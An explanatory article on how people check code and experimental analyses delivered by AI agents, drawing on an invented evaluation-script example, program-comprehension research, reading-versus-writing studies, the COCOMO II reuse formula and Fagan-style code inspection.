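# The human effort of checking AI-generated code and experimental analyses

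## What a person has to check when an agent delivers work

Checking AI-generated work means deciding whether code or an analysis that an AI system produced is correct enough to use. Programmers have long read each other's code, and scientists each other's results, but the job has changed as companies and research groups have begun to hand whole tasks to *agents*. These are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing a program and running experiments with it, with little human input. The person who receives the result did not write the code and usually did not watch the experiments run, but still has to decide how much to read, test or repeat before relying on it.

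The largest AI companies report that AI now writes most of their new code. Google put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and said that human developers review the code (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference that his company's share was roughly 80% (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*). Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*).

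These are the companies' own counts, and all three sell coding tools. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", so it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said in an interview that the percentage no longer means much (Mint, *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*). The share is probably much lower elsewhere. A January study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), estimated that AI writes about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, the main code-sharing site.

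Even if the companies' counts are generous, they indicate that people there read and test most new code rather than write it. This checking takes time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times rose at firms that adopted agents. According to a company figure reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a human to give instructions, decisions or approvals.

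### What an agent does and what it hands back

An agent starts from a written request. It opens the relevant files, writes or changes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging option that caused the crash by trying one setting at a time, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

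In research, the loop is similar. The agent writes the code for an experiment, launches the runs, collects the numbers, draws plots and writes up what it found. A *delivery* is everything the agent hands back for one task: code, results, plots, a written summary and logs (the records that programs write as they run). *Checking* is all the work of deciding whether a delivery is good enough to use, including reading it, testing it, re-running it or comparing it with something else. The crashed training jobs were easy to check because a job either crashes or keeps running, but few research results come with such a clear signal.

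Software teams' standard way of checking code is *code review*. A programmer or an agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code that shows which lines to add and which to remove. (Some companies call it a diff, and Google calls it a changelist.) Before the team accepts the change, someone other than the author examines it and can ask questions, demand corrections or approve it. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude also reads each change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

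Part of the routine is automated. An *automated test* is a short program that runs a piece of the code on an input with a known right answer and checks whether the output matches. Large projects collect thousands of tests and run them on every pull request. SWE-bench, a widely used measure of how well AI models program, also uses tests. The model gets a real bug report, and its fix has to pass the project's own tests. Tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. A researcher who works alone with an agent may have neither tests nor a second person to read the code.

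### An invented example

Suppose that a researcher has a small language model that answers multiple-choice questions, and asks an agent to find out whether a change to the way the model is trained would make it more accurate. The case is invented, though the delivery is of an ordinary kind. The next morning the agent returns:

- a 600-line evaluation script, the program that puts the test questions to each trained model and counts the right answers;
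- logs of 40 training runs, made up of 20 variants of the training method with two random seeds each (a seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order in which the model sees its training data);
- a table in which the best variant raises accuracy from 71.2%, the figure for the existing method, to 74.0%;
- a one-page summary that recommends this variant.

The summary takes two minutes to read. A careful reviewer would need a couple of hours to read the script, and the logs are longer still. Before starting on either, it helps the researcher to know what reading them could and could not reveal. The researcher has four separate things to check: whether the delivered work runs, whether it does what they asked, whether they asked for the right thing, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

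### Four questions that need different information

The easiest of these checks is whether the delivered code runs. The researcher needs a machine with the right software and data, but hardly any understanding of the code. If the agent kept the trained models, the researcher can run the script on the best one and see whether it finishes and prints 74.0%. Repeating all 40 training runs would take as much computing time as the agent used, so most people would look through the logs and perhaps repeat one or two runs.

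Agents can do much of the work of reproducing results. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that their scores were nearly perfect fifteen months later. But a script with a mistake in it gives the same wrong number every time, so getting 74.0% twice confirms that the script produced the number without establishing what the script measures.

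Suppose an agent's 600-line script prints an accuracy of 74.0%. The researcher had asked for accuracy on questions that played no part in the experiment, but the script opens the file of questions that the agent used to choose between variants. The script runs without crashing, and it would pass a test that feeds in ten answers, seven of them correct, and checks that the result is 70%, because the arithmetic is right. To find the mistake, the researcher needs the original request, the lines that load the data, and some knowledge of what each file contains. A test could also catch it if somebody had written one for that part of the request, but an agent that misread the request may well build the same misreading into its tests.

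Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge sessions from its own use of agents. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did the user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate may be too high, since a session with a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed would presumably count as successful.

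Even if the script opens the right file, the researcher may have asked for the wrong thing. For example, if the model will eventually answer questions that people type in their own words, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions could be a poor guide to how well it will do. An agent that measures that accuracy exactly as requested would then return a precise answer of little use. Reading the script will not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the request. The checker also needs to know the *intent*, meaning what somebody wanted the analysis to achieve and the reasons for the choices in it. Some of that may be in the request, but the rest is in the researcher's head or in a conversation with colleagues that the agent never saw.

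The researcher could have answered this question before the agent started and avoided 40 training runs. It is also the question that agents currently help with least. Anthropic writes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

Even if the script is correct and these questions are the right ones to use, the researcher still has to decide whether the gain of 2.8 percentage points is more than luck. Two runs of the same variant with different seeds will reach somewhat different accuracies, and two seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread. The agent also tried twenty variants and recommended the one with the highest score. The highest of twenty noisy scores will tend to beat the existing method even if none of the changes had any effect. To judge the gain, the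 researcher needs the spread between seeds, the results of the other nineteen variants and the origin of the 71.2%, which might come from the same script or from an older one with different settings. Almost all of this is in the logs and the table rather than the code, and interpreting it takes statistical judgement more than programming skill.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined working time,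 at a cost of about $18,000 in computing.

By the scoring rules, the agents did what the company asked and did it far better than the two researchers. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic uses in its products. Somebody had to try the method on larger models to find this out, because re-running the scoring and reading every line of code could not show whether the finding would generalize.

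Some of the four kinds of failure are also easier to notice than others. A crash is hard to miss, but work with a wrong file, a badly chosen measure or a lucky seed looks just like sound work, with tidy code and a clear summary. *Surface plausibility* is the quality of looking correct and well made, whether or not the content is right. A *missed error* is one that remains after somebody has checked and accepted the work. In the invented example, every candidate except the crash could easily become a missed error.

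### The load on the checker's mind

Most of this checking relies on *working memory*, which briefly stores the information a person is using. It holds only a few unrelated items at once, and new items push out old ones. *Cognitive load* is the demand that a task makes on working memory and attention. To notice that the script opens the wrong file, the researcher has to remember what the request specified, which questions are in which file, and perhaps what value a variable received 300 lines earlier, all while reading the line in question. Familiarity reduces this load, since an experienced programmer takes in a common pattern as one item where a beginner sees several. It helps less when somebody else wrote the code. Anthropic says that fixing other people's bugs is so slow partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads.

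*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) distinguishes the *oversight burden*, the total effort of reviewing, repairing and integrating what an AI tool produces, from *cognitive overload*, the mental strain of weighing and filtering its suggestions. In a field study it describes, engineers asked for a moderately complex feature, a data validation layer, and got back long outputs with alternative versions, optional settings and extra helper functions. Much of the output was technically useful, and the engineers' effort went into deciding which version suited the rest of their system and removing the others.

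The column draws on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, so it is better evidence for what the strain consists of than for how common it is. A programmer can read and discard a one-line completion in a moment, but a whole class or a set of tests needs careful inspection. Gəruslu argues that the effort of oversight grows faster than the size of the output, particularly when the request was vague. If he is right, a 600-line script takes more than ten times as much effort to check as a 60-line one.

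## How people understand code they did not write

Before the researcher can judge a script that an agent delivered, they have to work out what it does. Working out what code does and why is called *program comprehension*. Psychologists and computer scientists were studying it decades before AI could write useful programs, because programmers already spent much of their time on other people's code. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) cites an estimate that professional programmers spent more than half their time changing and updating existing programs, which somebody else had usually written. That time includes writing and testing the changes as well as reading the code.

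Suppose that the 600-line evaluation script from the invented example contains the following function. (A function is a named piece of a program that takes some inputs and returns a result.)

```python
def evaluate(model, split="test"):
    questions = load_questions(PATHS[split])
    correct = 0
    for q in questions:
        answer = model.choose(q["text"], q["options"])
        if answer == q["key"]:
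            correct = correct + 1
    return 100 * correct / len(questions)
```

The function puts each question to a trained model, counts the right answers and returns the percentage. A programmer could read its eight lines in about a minute, but could not tell from them alone whether the 74.0% in the agent's table is the accuracy the researcher asked for.

### Starting from a guess

Many readers would guess from the name `evaluate` and the word "test" that the function measures accuracy on questions that played no part in the experiment, then look for lines that fit. This is *top-down* reading, the basis of Brooks's 1983 model of program comprehension. In Brooks's account, the reader starts with a broad guess about what the whole program does, then splits it into smaller guesses until each one matches particular lines. If the script measures accuracy, it should load some questions, compare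 the model's answers with the right ones and divide one number by another. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares Brooks's model with five others.

To confirm a guess, readers look for *beacons*, familiar signs of what a piece of code is for. A swap of two values inside a loop is a beacon for sorting, and so is a procedure named Sort. In `evaluate`, the count that goes up when an answer matches the key is a beacon for accuracy.

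Brooks listed three ways a guess can fail: the reader may find no code to confirm it, code that no guess explains, or code that fits two different guesses. The last is the most worrying for a checker. The eight lines above fit "accuracy on unseen questions" and "accuracy on the questions the agent used to choose between variants" equally well. A reader will notice the ambiguity only if they have thought of both, and the word "test" suggests only the first.

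### Building up from the lines

A reader who has never seen an evaluation script has no good guess to start from, so they have to read *bottom-up*, working out what each line does and then combining lines into larger units. Here is how that might go for `evaluate`.

The first line defines a function, `evaluate`, that takes a trained model and the name of a set of questions. The set is "test" unless the call to `evaluate` specifies a different one. The reader has to find that call, which may be hundreds of lines away, or assume that it uses "test".

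The second line requires the most outside knowledge. `PATHS` is a table of file names defined about 300 lines earlier, near the top of the script. Its entry for "test" is `questions_b.jsonl`, which doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what that file contains. `load_questions` is defined in another file. Its name suggests that it returns every question, but suppose it leaves out questions that are too long for the model.

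The next five lines are easier. The script starts a count at zero, goes through the questions one at a time, and adds one whenever the model's answer equals the key. These lines don't show what `model.choose` returns. If it returned the full text of an option while the key was a letter, no answer would match and the script would report 0%. A reader who guessed wrong about this would soon find out, because nobody would believe that score.

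The last line divides the count by the number of questions the script loaded. Suppose the file holds 1,000 questions, the loader left out 100 long ones, and the model got 666 of the other 900 right. The function then returns 74.0%. If the model would have failed all the long questions, its accuracy on the whole file would be 66.6%. A reader who assumed that `load_questions` loads everything has no reason to doubt the 74.0%, since it is the kind of result the researcher was hoping for.

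By the time readers reach the division, they need to remember which set the call asked for, which file holds that set, whether the loader returned all of it, and what form the answers take. People cope with this by *chunking*, or replacing several items in memory with one label. The five lines in the middle become "count the right answers", and the whole function becomes "measure accuracy". This frees working memory for the rest of the script, but a reader who has labeled the second line "load the test questions" will probably not go back to check which questions those were.

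Pennington tested what programmers understand first when they read unfamiliar code. She recruited 80 professional programmers with about ten years' experience, half of whom used COBOL and half Fortran. Each studied eight 15-line segments that she had adapted from programs in everyday use, spending four and a half minutes on each segment. They then answered yes-or-no questions from memory. The examples below reword her questions about a segment that averages customers' orders.

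| What the question was about | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow (the order in which steps run) | Does the program count the last record in the file? | 21% |
| Data flow (how one value affects another) | Does the number of clients affect the average for active clients? | 28% |
| State (what is true at a given moment) | Does the record number have a known value when the program reaches the exit? | 30% |
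| Function (what the program achieves) | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

An error rate of 34% is poor for experienced programmers reading 15 lines of code, since someone guessing would get half the answers wrong. The high error rate on questions about function came mainly from the COBOL programmers, while the Fortran programmers had more trouble with data flow and state. The percentages are rough because there were only nine or ten questions of each kind, but both groups did best on the details of individual steps and the order in which they ran.

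Pennington also timed how quickly the programmers recognized lines they had studied. They recognized a line about a tenth of a second faster when the previous line on the list came from the same block of steps than when it served the same purpose but came from elsewhere in the segment. She concluded that they had organized the code in memory mainly by the order of its steps.

If the same holds for `evaluate`, a checker will easily answer "Does the count start at zero?" but have more trouble with "Is this accuracy on unseen questions?", the question that matters to the researcher.

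Fifteen lines without context may not fairly test whether people can grasp a program's purpose. In a second study, Pennington gave the 40 programmers with the highest and lowest scores a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to plan space for cables in buildings. An opening comment explained what the program was for. The programmers studied it for 45 minutes, wrote a summary and answered questions. In their summaries, 57% of the statements described steps and only 13% described what the program achieved. Pennington used the programmers' explanations to discount lucky guesses, and by that count the stronger group missed about 40% of the questions and the weaker group about 60%. They would presumably have done better with the code in front of them. But Pennington mentions that some who talked aloud seemed confident in what they had understood, although she did not measure their confidence.

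The programmers then had 30 minutes to change the program. When they answered a second set of questions, they did best on data flow and function and worse on control flow. The extra time could explain some of this shift, but Pennington thought the task itself mattered more, because the shift was larger among programmers she had asked to think aloud while they worked. If she is right, a person who only reads an agent's code does not do the kind of work that helped these programmers understand what the program was for.

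### Wrong guesses that survive

Whichever way they read, people come across things they can't explain. In *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), Letovsky recorded what professional programmers said aloud as they tried to understand a program, and picked out their questions and conjectures. A conjecture might be about what something is, how the program does something, or why a piece of code is there. Conjectures range from wild guesses to near certainty. For `evaluate`, "`questions_b` holds the test questions" is a conjecture about what, and "somebody set these questions aside to make the result fair" is a conjecture about why.

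In Letovsky's model, the reader gradually links each goal of the program to the code that achieves it, though some links stay incomplete for a while. Ideally the reader would remember each open question until they answered it. An experiment in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) suggests that under time pressure people often settle for a plausible answer instead.

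In the experiment, six professional programmers had 90 minutes to add a feature to a program of about 300 lines that managed a database of names, addresses and phone numbers. The program could already delete a record, and the new feature had to let the user restore a deleted record. Three of the six programmers finished.

The existing code for deletion ended by setting a variable, `IREC`, to zero. This switched off a shortcut elsewhere in the program that reused the previous record if the user asked for the same name twice. One programmer thought the line marked the deleted record as nonexistent, because the documentation said that `IREC` held the position of the current record, or zero if there was no such record. Because he didn't know about the shortcut, his new version searched the whole database unnecessarily whenever somebody restored a record straight after deleting it. The program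 still gave the right answers, so a user would have been unlikely to notice.

Another programmer was puzzled by the same line and followed the variable through the program until he found out what the zero did. Two of the six showed no visible reaction. They may have understood the line or read past it.

A different line added one to a count of changes to the database. The programmer copying it wondered whether restoring a record was a change, and decided "I guess so." The program used the count at the end of a session to decide whether to save the database. A restoration cancels a deletion, so the count should have gone down. He could have learned this from a line in the main program, but he was looking at the deletion code.

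Letovsky and Soloway use the term *delocalized plan* for lines of code that work together but are far apart in the program. Readers usually recognize such lines as a unit when they are close together, but when the lines are scattered, readers tend to explain each one from whatever is nearby. Documentation that some of the programmers called better than average did not prevent this. It described what each variable contained but not what the value was for. Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting both.

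The invented script measures the winning variant on the same questions that the agent used to choose it, and this mistake could survive for the same reason. A reader can learn from the logs that the agent ranked the variants by their scores on `questions_b`, and from the table near the top of the script that `evaluate` uses `questions_b` too. Each fact looks harmless by itself, so the reader has to combine them to see the problem. The file that the researcher had set aside for the final test, say `questions_c`, does not appear in the script, so reading it from top to bottom will not remind anyone of that file.

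### Why familiar patterns help

Experienced programmers know many *programming plans*, which are standard ways to do common tasks. To count something, for example, a program sets a variable to zero and adds one for each occurrence. Programmers also rely on conventions that researchers call *rules of discourse*. For instance, a program should not contain code that never runs, and a line should not do a second job in a way that isn't obvious.

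Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), concluded from two studies that experts use both kinds of knowledge. In this line of research, as Pennington describes it, researchers removed a line from a program and asked people to fill it in. Programmers tended to write a line that fit the familiar pattern, and they found a program harder to understand when it broke the pattern. According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, experts did significantly better on code that followed the plans they knew, and unconventional code was much harder even for them.

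Suppose that the variable `correct` counted the wrong answers, and the last line of `evaluate` subtracted it from the number of questions before dividing. The function would return the same percentage, but on every line that mentions `correct`, the reader would have to remember that it holds the number of wrong answers. The zero in the database program was hard to understand for a similar reason, since that line used a variable for a second purpose unrelated to its usual one.

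Conventions can also make readers less careful. Von Mayrhauser and Vans note that many experts, once they recognize a familiar plan, match it to the code without analysing the code in depth. This is usually sensible, because reading would otherwise take far too long, but a reader may not notice when a tidy piece of code is unnecessary or wrong. The database program stored copies of two values that it already had, and almost no one who read it noticed that the copies were redundant. The function `evaluate` follows the usual conventions, so it is easy to read, but readers may also be more likely to accept it with the wrong file.

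Researchers disagreed about how early readers use these patterns. If experts understood a program by recognizing its plans, lines that serve the same purpose should be close together in memory, and questions about function should be easy. Pennington found the opposite in both cases. She thought plans might still matter at later stages of understanding. Her programmers also read short fragments out of context, so they had little basis for guessing the code's purpose. Top-down reading is probably more common when someone already knows the kind of program, as a researcher who has written ten evaluation scripts would.

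### Moving between guesses and lines

Von Mayrhauser and Vans argue that neither kind of reading is enough for a large program. In their model, which combines the two, the reader builds three connected descriptions of the code: the steps the program carries out, what those steps mean in the real world, and a top-down account that starts from the program's overall goals. For a stock-control program, the first might contain "subtract `sold` from `pcboards`" and the second "reduce the stock by the number of circuit boards sold".

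The reader can switch between these descriptions at any time. Someone reading the evaluation script might first guess that it measures accuracy, then reach `load_questions`, which they don't recognize and would have to read line by line. If they found that it skips long questions, they might return to their original guess and change it to "measures accuracy on short questions". Von Mayrhauser and Vans found in their experiments that programmers switched in this way.

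Most of the evidence for these models comes from small programs. When von Mayrhauser and Vans reviewed the experiments in 1995, they found only two that used programs of between 900 and 40,000 lines, and one that used anything longer. Researchers have mostly studied programs close in size to a 600-line evaluation script, rather than large company codebases, where the lines relevant to a change might be in dozens of files.

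Most of the models also assume that the reader wants to understand the whole program, but someone checking delivered code may need to know only a few things about it. The researcher could search the script for every line that opens a file, find out what each file contains, and compare the list with the original request. They would then discover the use of `questions_b` without having to understand the other 590 or so lines, but they would need to know in advance that the choice of file was worth checking.

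## Whether reading code is harder than writing it

People misread unfamiliar code so easily that the researcher might wonder whether writing the evaluation script from scratch would be less trouble. Many programmers believe that reading code is harder than writing it. The usual source for this saying is *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay that Joel Spolsky, co-founder of a software company, published on his website Joel on Software. He called the idea a fundamental law of programming.

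Spolsky was writing about Netscape, which had gone almost three years without a major release of its web browser because it was rewriting the code from scratch. He thought programmers make this mistake because they find old code hard to read and conclude that it is a mess. His example is a two-page function that only has to display a window but has collected lines nobody can explain. He says those lines are bug fixes, including one for computers that are short of memory and another for users who take out a floppy disk while the program is using a file on it. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, and a programmer who starts again throws the fixes away. Spolsky therefore advised keeping the old code, even though he thought reading code was harder than writing it.

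Spolsky's essay contains examples but no measurements. It also combines two complaints, that reading code is harder than writing it and that it is less fun. Spolsky says programmers write their own function for splitting up text because that is "easier and more fun" than working out how the existing one works, but a task can be less fun without taking longer. Spinellis, in *Reading, Writing, and Code*, repeats a similar saying and compares the difficulty to finding the way to a shopping mall when driving there for the first time.

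### What "harder" could mean

If "harder" means taking more time per line, reading most code is probably easier than writing it. A careful reviewer could read the 600-line evaluation script in a couple of hours, and few people could write and debug it that quickly. But the time depends on how well the reader has to understand the code. The professional programmers in Pennington's study read her longer program at about that pace and still misunderstood much of it.

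"Harder" could also mean more mental effort, but little evidence compares the effort of reading and writing code directly. In *Neurological Divide*, Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while they wrote code and prose. Writing code involved more activity in the right hemisphere than writing prose did, including in regions associated with attention, working memory and planning. The experiment didn't compare writing code with reading it, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that the two make different demands on the brain.

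People's impressions of their own effort may not settle the question either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read short Java programs, with an AI chatbot available for half of them. The students pressed a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which happened every few seconds. Slower responses indicate a higher cognitive load. Responses were 11.2% slower with the chatbot available, yet the students did not rate the work as more demanding. The experiment had no writing task, so it can't show whether reading takes more effort than writing, but it gives a reason to be careful with a claim that rests largely on how programmers feel about their work.

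Errors are a poor way to compare the difficulty of reading and writing code, because readers and writers make different kinds. For example, a writer can make the code open the wrong file, and a reader can miss that mistake. Exams for programming students come closest to a direct comparison, because students get marks for both skills.

### What students' exams show

These exams test reading in two main ways. In a *tracing* question, the student works through some code by hand and gives the value it produces. In an *explaining* question, the student describes the purpose of the code in plain English.

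Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exams of 38 students who had finished one semester of Java. On average, the students earned 77% of the marks for tracing code without loops, 48% for tracing loops, 40% for explaining what code was for and 37% for writing code. Tracing code without loops was much easier for them than writing code, but explaining code was about as hard as writing it. The professionals in Pennington's study also did better on questions about single steps than on questions about the code's purpose.

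Marks for tracing loops accounted for 15% of the variation in marks for writing, marks for explaining accounted for 7%, and the two together accounted for 46%. Many researchers took this as a sign that students learn to trace first, then to explain, and then to write. Lister and colleagues had already suggested something similar in *A multi-national study of reading and tracing skills in novice programmers* (2004). About a quarter of their students did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about short pieces of code, so some students who cannot write a program may be unable to read one either. If reading is a step towards writing, beginners should usually find reading easier, which is the opposite of Spolsky's law.

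Later work makes this order of learning less certain. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with more than 600 students on a Python course (*Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*). They compared hundreds of possible relationships between the skills on each of four exams. The original order was not among those that fit best, and the best ones differed from exam to exam. Fowler and colleagues also note that this kind of analysis shows only which skills are correlated.

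Simon, Lopez and colleagues (2009), in *Surely We Must Learn to Read before We Learn to Write!*, found no statistical evidence that weaker students do better on writing questions than on comparable reading questions. Weaker students on one beginners' course did do markedly better on the writing questions, which seemed to support Spolsky, but students at a second institution did not show the same pattern.

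It is difficult to tell whether reading code is harder than writing it, mainly because nobody has a reliable way to make a reading question and a writing question equally difficult. The choice of questions can change which skill the same students appear to find harder, as Pelchen, Mathieson and Lister show in *On the Evidence for a Learning Hierarchy in Data Structures Exams*, although their exam tested tracing and explaining code rather than writing it. They compared one difficult tracing question with two explaining questions. When the explaining question was also difficult, 70 students got only the tracing right and 13 got only the explanation right. When it was easy, 25 got only the tracing right and 76 got only the explanation right.

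No experiment seems to have settled whether reading code is harder than writing it. A good one would ask some experienced programmers to write a program from a specification, and others to decide whether a finished program meets that specification. Both groups would have to reach the same confidence, and the researchers would compare the time they took and the errors that remained. The student exams are a poor substitute because their questions use short pieces of code with no history, while Spolsky was writing about large programs full of other people's decisions.

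### A formula for the cost of unfamiliar code

Managers who had to budget for software could not wait for this experiment. They needed to know whether to adapt existing code or write new code, and some used COCOMO II, a model that predicts how much work a software project will take. It converts adapted code into the number of new lines that would take the same effort. The formula is in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000). When the adaptation factor, AAF, is 50 or less, it is:

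**relative cost = [AA + AAF × (1 + 0.02 × SU × UNFM)] / 100**

A relative cost of 1 means that adapting the code takes as much effort as writing it afresh. The terms are:

- **AA**, *assessment and assimilation*, is the effort of deciding whether the code is suitable and fitting its description into that of the whole product. It runs from 0 for no effort to 8 for extensive testing and documentation.
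- **AAF**, the *adaptation adjustment factor*, measures how much work the changes involve. It is 40% of the percentage of the design that changes, plus 30% of the percentage of the code that changes, plus 30% of the integration effort. (Integration effort means the work of fitting the code into the product and testing the result, as a percentage of the usual amount for software of that size.)
- **SU**, *software understanding*, runs from 10 for clear, well-documented code to 50 for tangled code with little or no documentation.
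- **UNFM**, *unfamiliarity*, runs from 0 for a programmer who works with the code every day to 1 for one who has never seen it.

Suppose the researcher adapts the agent's 600-line script to a new set of questions, which means changing 25% of the design and 50% of the code, and needs 50% of the usual integration effort. AAF is then 10 + 15 + 15 = 40. Let AA be 4, for some testing, and SU be 30, the middle of the scale. UNFM is 1 because the researcher has never seen the script.

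The understanding term is 1 + 0.02 × 30 × 1 = 1.6. Multiplying it by 40 gives 64, and adding the 4 for assessment gives 68. The relative effort is therefore 0.68, so adapting the script is as much work as writing 408 new lines.

For somebody who already knew the script, UNFM would be 0 and the relative effort would be 0.44, or 264 lines. The difference of 144 lines is the effort of understanding the code, which is more than a third of the stranger's total. The table shows how the result changes with the reader and the quality of the code, with AA still at 4 and AAF at 40.

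| Reader and code | SU | UNFM | Relative cost | Equivalent new lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code completely | 30 | 0 | 0.44 | 264 |
| New to the code, which is clear and well documented | 10 | 1 | 0.52 | 312 |
| Somewhat familiar with average code | 30 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 322 |
| New to average code | 30 | 1 | 0.68 | 408 |
| New to the code, which is tangled and undocumented | 50 | 1 | 0.84 | 504 |

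All of these are below 1, so adapting the script would still take less effort than writing a new one. Larger changes can reverse this. When AAF is above 50, the formula becomes (AA + AAF + SU × UNFM) / 100. With the same 4 for assessment and 30 for understanding, someone completely unfamiliar with the code would need as much effort to adapt the script as to write a new one when AAF is 66. According to the manual, adapting code can take twice the effort of writing it afresh in the worst case.

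The formula comes partly from Selby's 1988 analysis of nearly 3,000 reused modules (separate parts of programs) at a NASA software laboratory. Selby found that reusing a module without changing it still cost about 5% as much as writing new code, and that small changes were disproportionately expensive. According to the manual, this is because programmers have to understand the code they change and check its connections with the rest of the program. If a program has ten modules, for example, changing two of them means checking 17 of the 45 possible connections.

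This evidence supports the general shape of the formula better than its exact numbers. The USC Center for Software Engineering also fitted COCOMO II to 161 projects, but the manual cites them as the basis for its general estimates of effort and schedule, not for the SU and UNFM scales. A user chooses the SU score by judging the code's structure, its documentation and how clearly it matches its task, so the 0.68 is a rough estimate. It also covers the whole job of adapting code, including writing and testing the changes, not just reading.

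The model adds no effort for understanding code that nobody changes, because programmers can use an unmodified component as a *black box*, knowing only its inputs and outputs. They still have to assess and integrate it. With AA at 4 and integration at 20% of the usual effort, the relative effort would be 0.10.

This is reasonable for a component that many people have already used and tested, but much less so for a script that an agent wrote last night. The researcher may not want to change the script, but still has to find out whether it opens the right file. The closest term in the formula to this checking is AA, which never exceeds 8% of the effort of writing new code, or 48 lines' worth for this script. That limit was chosen for deciding whether existing software was suitable, and it may be far too low for deciding whether a new result is true.

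### When reading costs more than writing

Reading code can easily take more effort than writing it when the reasons for the code are missing. A programmer who adds a line to handle low memory knows why it is there, but the next reader may have to work out the problem from the line itself. In the invented script, `load_questions` leaves out long questions. The model may be unable to process them, or somebody may have removed them for a quick trial run and forgotten to put them back. The code is the same in both cases, so the researcher might spend longer finding out the reason than writing a new loader. For the best SU score, the documentation has to include the reasons for the design.

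An unfamiliar setting makes this worse, though it can also make writing harder. A researcher who knows the question files could write the eight lines of `evaluate` in a few minutes, and might need longer to follow the agent's version through two other parts of the code. By contrast, the programmers who added a feature to Letovsky and Soloway's database had to learn how the existing program worked whether they copied its code or wrote their own. Reading is therefore hardest relative to writing when the reader knows the task but not the code.

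Code takes more effort to read when the reader has to modify it, because a change can break something they have not looked at. Changing how a script stores its results, for example, requires finding every line that depends on the storage, which someone who only wants to run the script can ignore. By the COCOMO II formula, if someone unfamiliar with an average piece of code has to rework about two-thirds of it, writing it again would take about the same effort.

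The effort of reading code also depends on how sure the reader needs to be. A quick look is enough to learn that the script measures accuracy. If the researcher wants to publish the 74.0%, they have to check every line that could affect that number, including lines that look ordinary. Code they wrote themselves would need careful checking too, since researchers also make mistakes. But they would know which file they had meant to open, and that could make writing a function as short as `evaluate` less work than reading it, though probably not all 600 lines.

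## How many defects code review finds, and how fast it can go

Suppose the researcher decides to read all 600 lines of the agent's script. Since the 1970s, companies and academics have studied how long code review should take and how many mistakes, or *defects*, reviewers catch in code that people wrote. In several of these studies, reviewers found about half of the defects. People seem to find somewhat more when they read slowly, but the evidence for any exact speed limit is weak.

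### Formal inspection

The most thorough kind of review is *formal inspection*, which Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), described from his experience at IBM. It usually involves four people: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, who runs the inspection and preferably comes from another project. They follow five steps:

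1. **Overview.** The group learns what the program is for and how it works. Fagan thought a team could skip this step when inspecting code rather than a design.
2. **Preparation.** Each person studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. They also study a checklist and a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. **Meeting.** One person explains the code to the others, covering every branch, at about 150 lines an hour. When somebody spots an error, the moderator writes it down and the group moves on without trying to solve it.
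4. **Rework.** The programmer fixes the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator makes sure that every problem has been dealt with. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan advised teams to stop after two hours, because they found fewer errors after that, and to hold at most two sessions a day.

At these speeds, 600 lines would take each person 4.8 hours of preparation and 4 hours of meetings. That is about 35 hours of work for a team of four, not counting the time to fix defects. Fagan's speeds were for parts of operating systems, and he expected simpler programs to go faster. At Aetna, an insurance company, a team inspecting a business program covered 709 lines an hour in preparation and 539 in meetings. At that pace, 600 lines would take a team of four about eight hours of combined work.

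The Aetna team worked fast, but its inspections of the design and code still found 82% of all the errors discovered by the time the program had been in use for six months. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, compared with an estimate of 62 from the company's software. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

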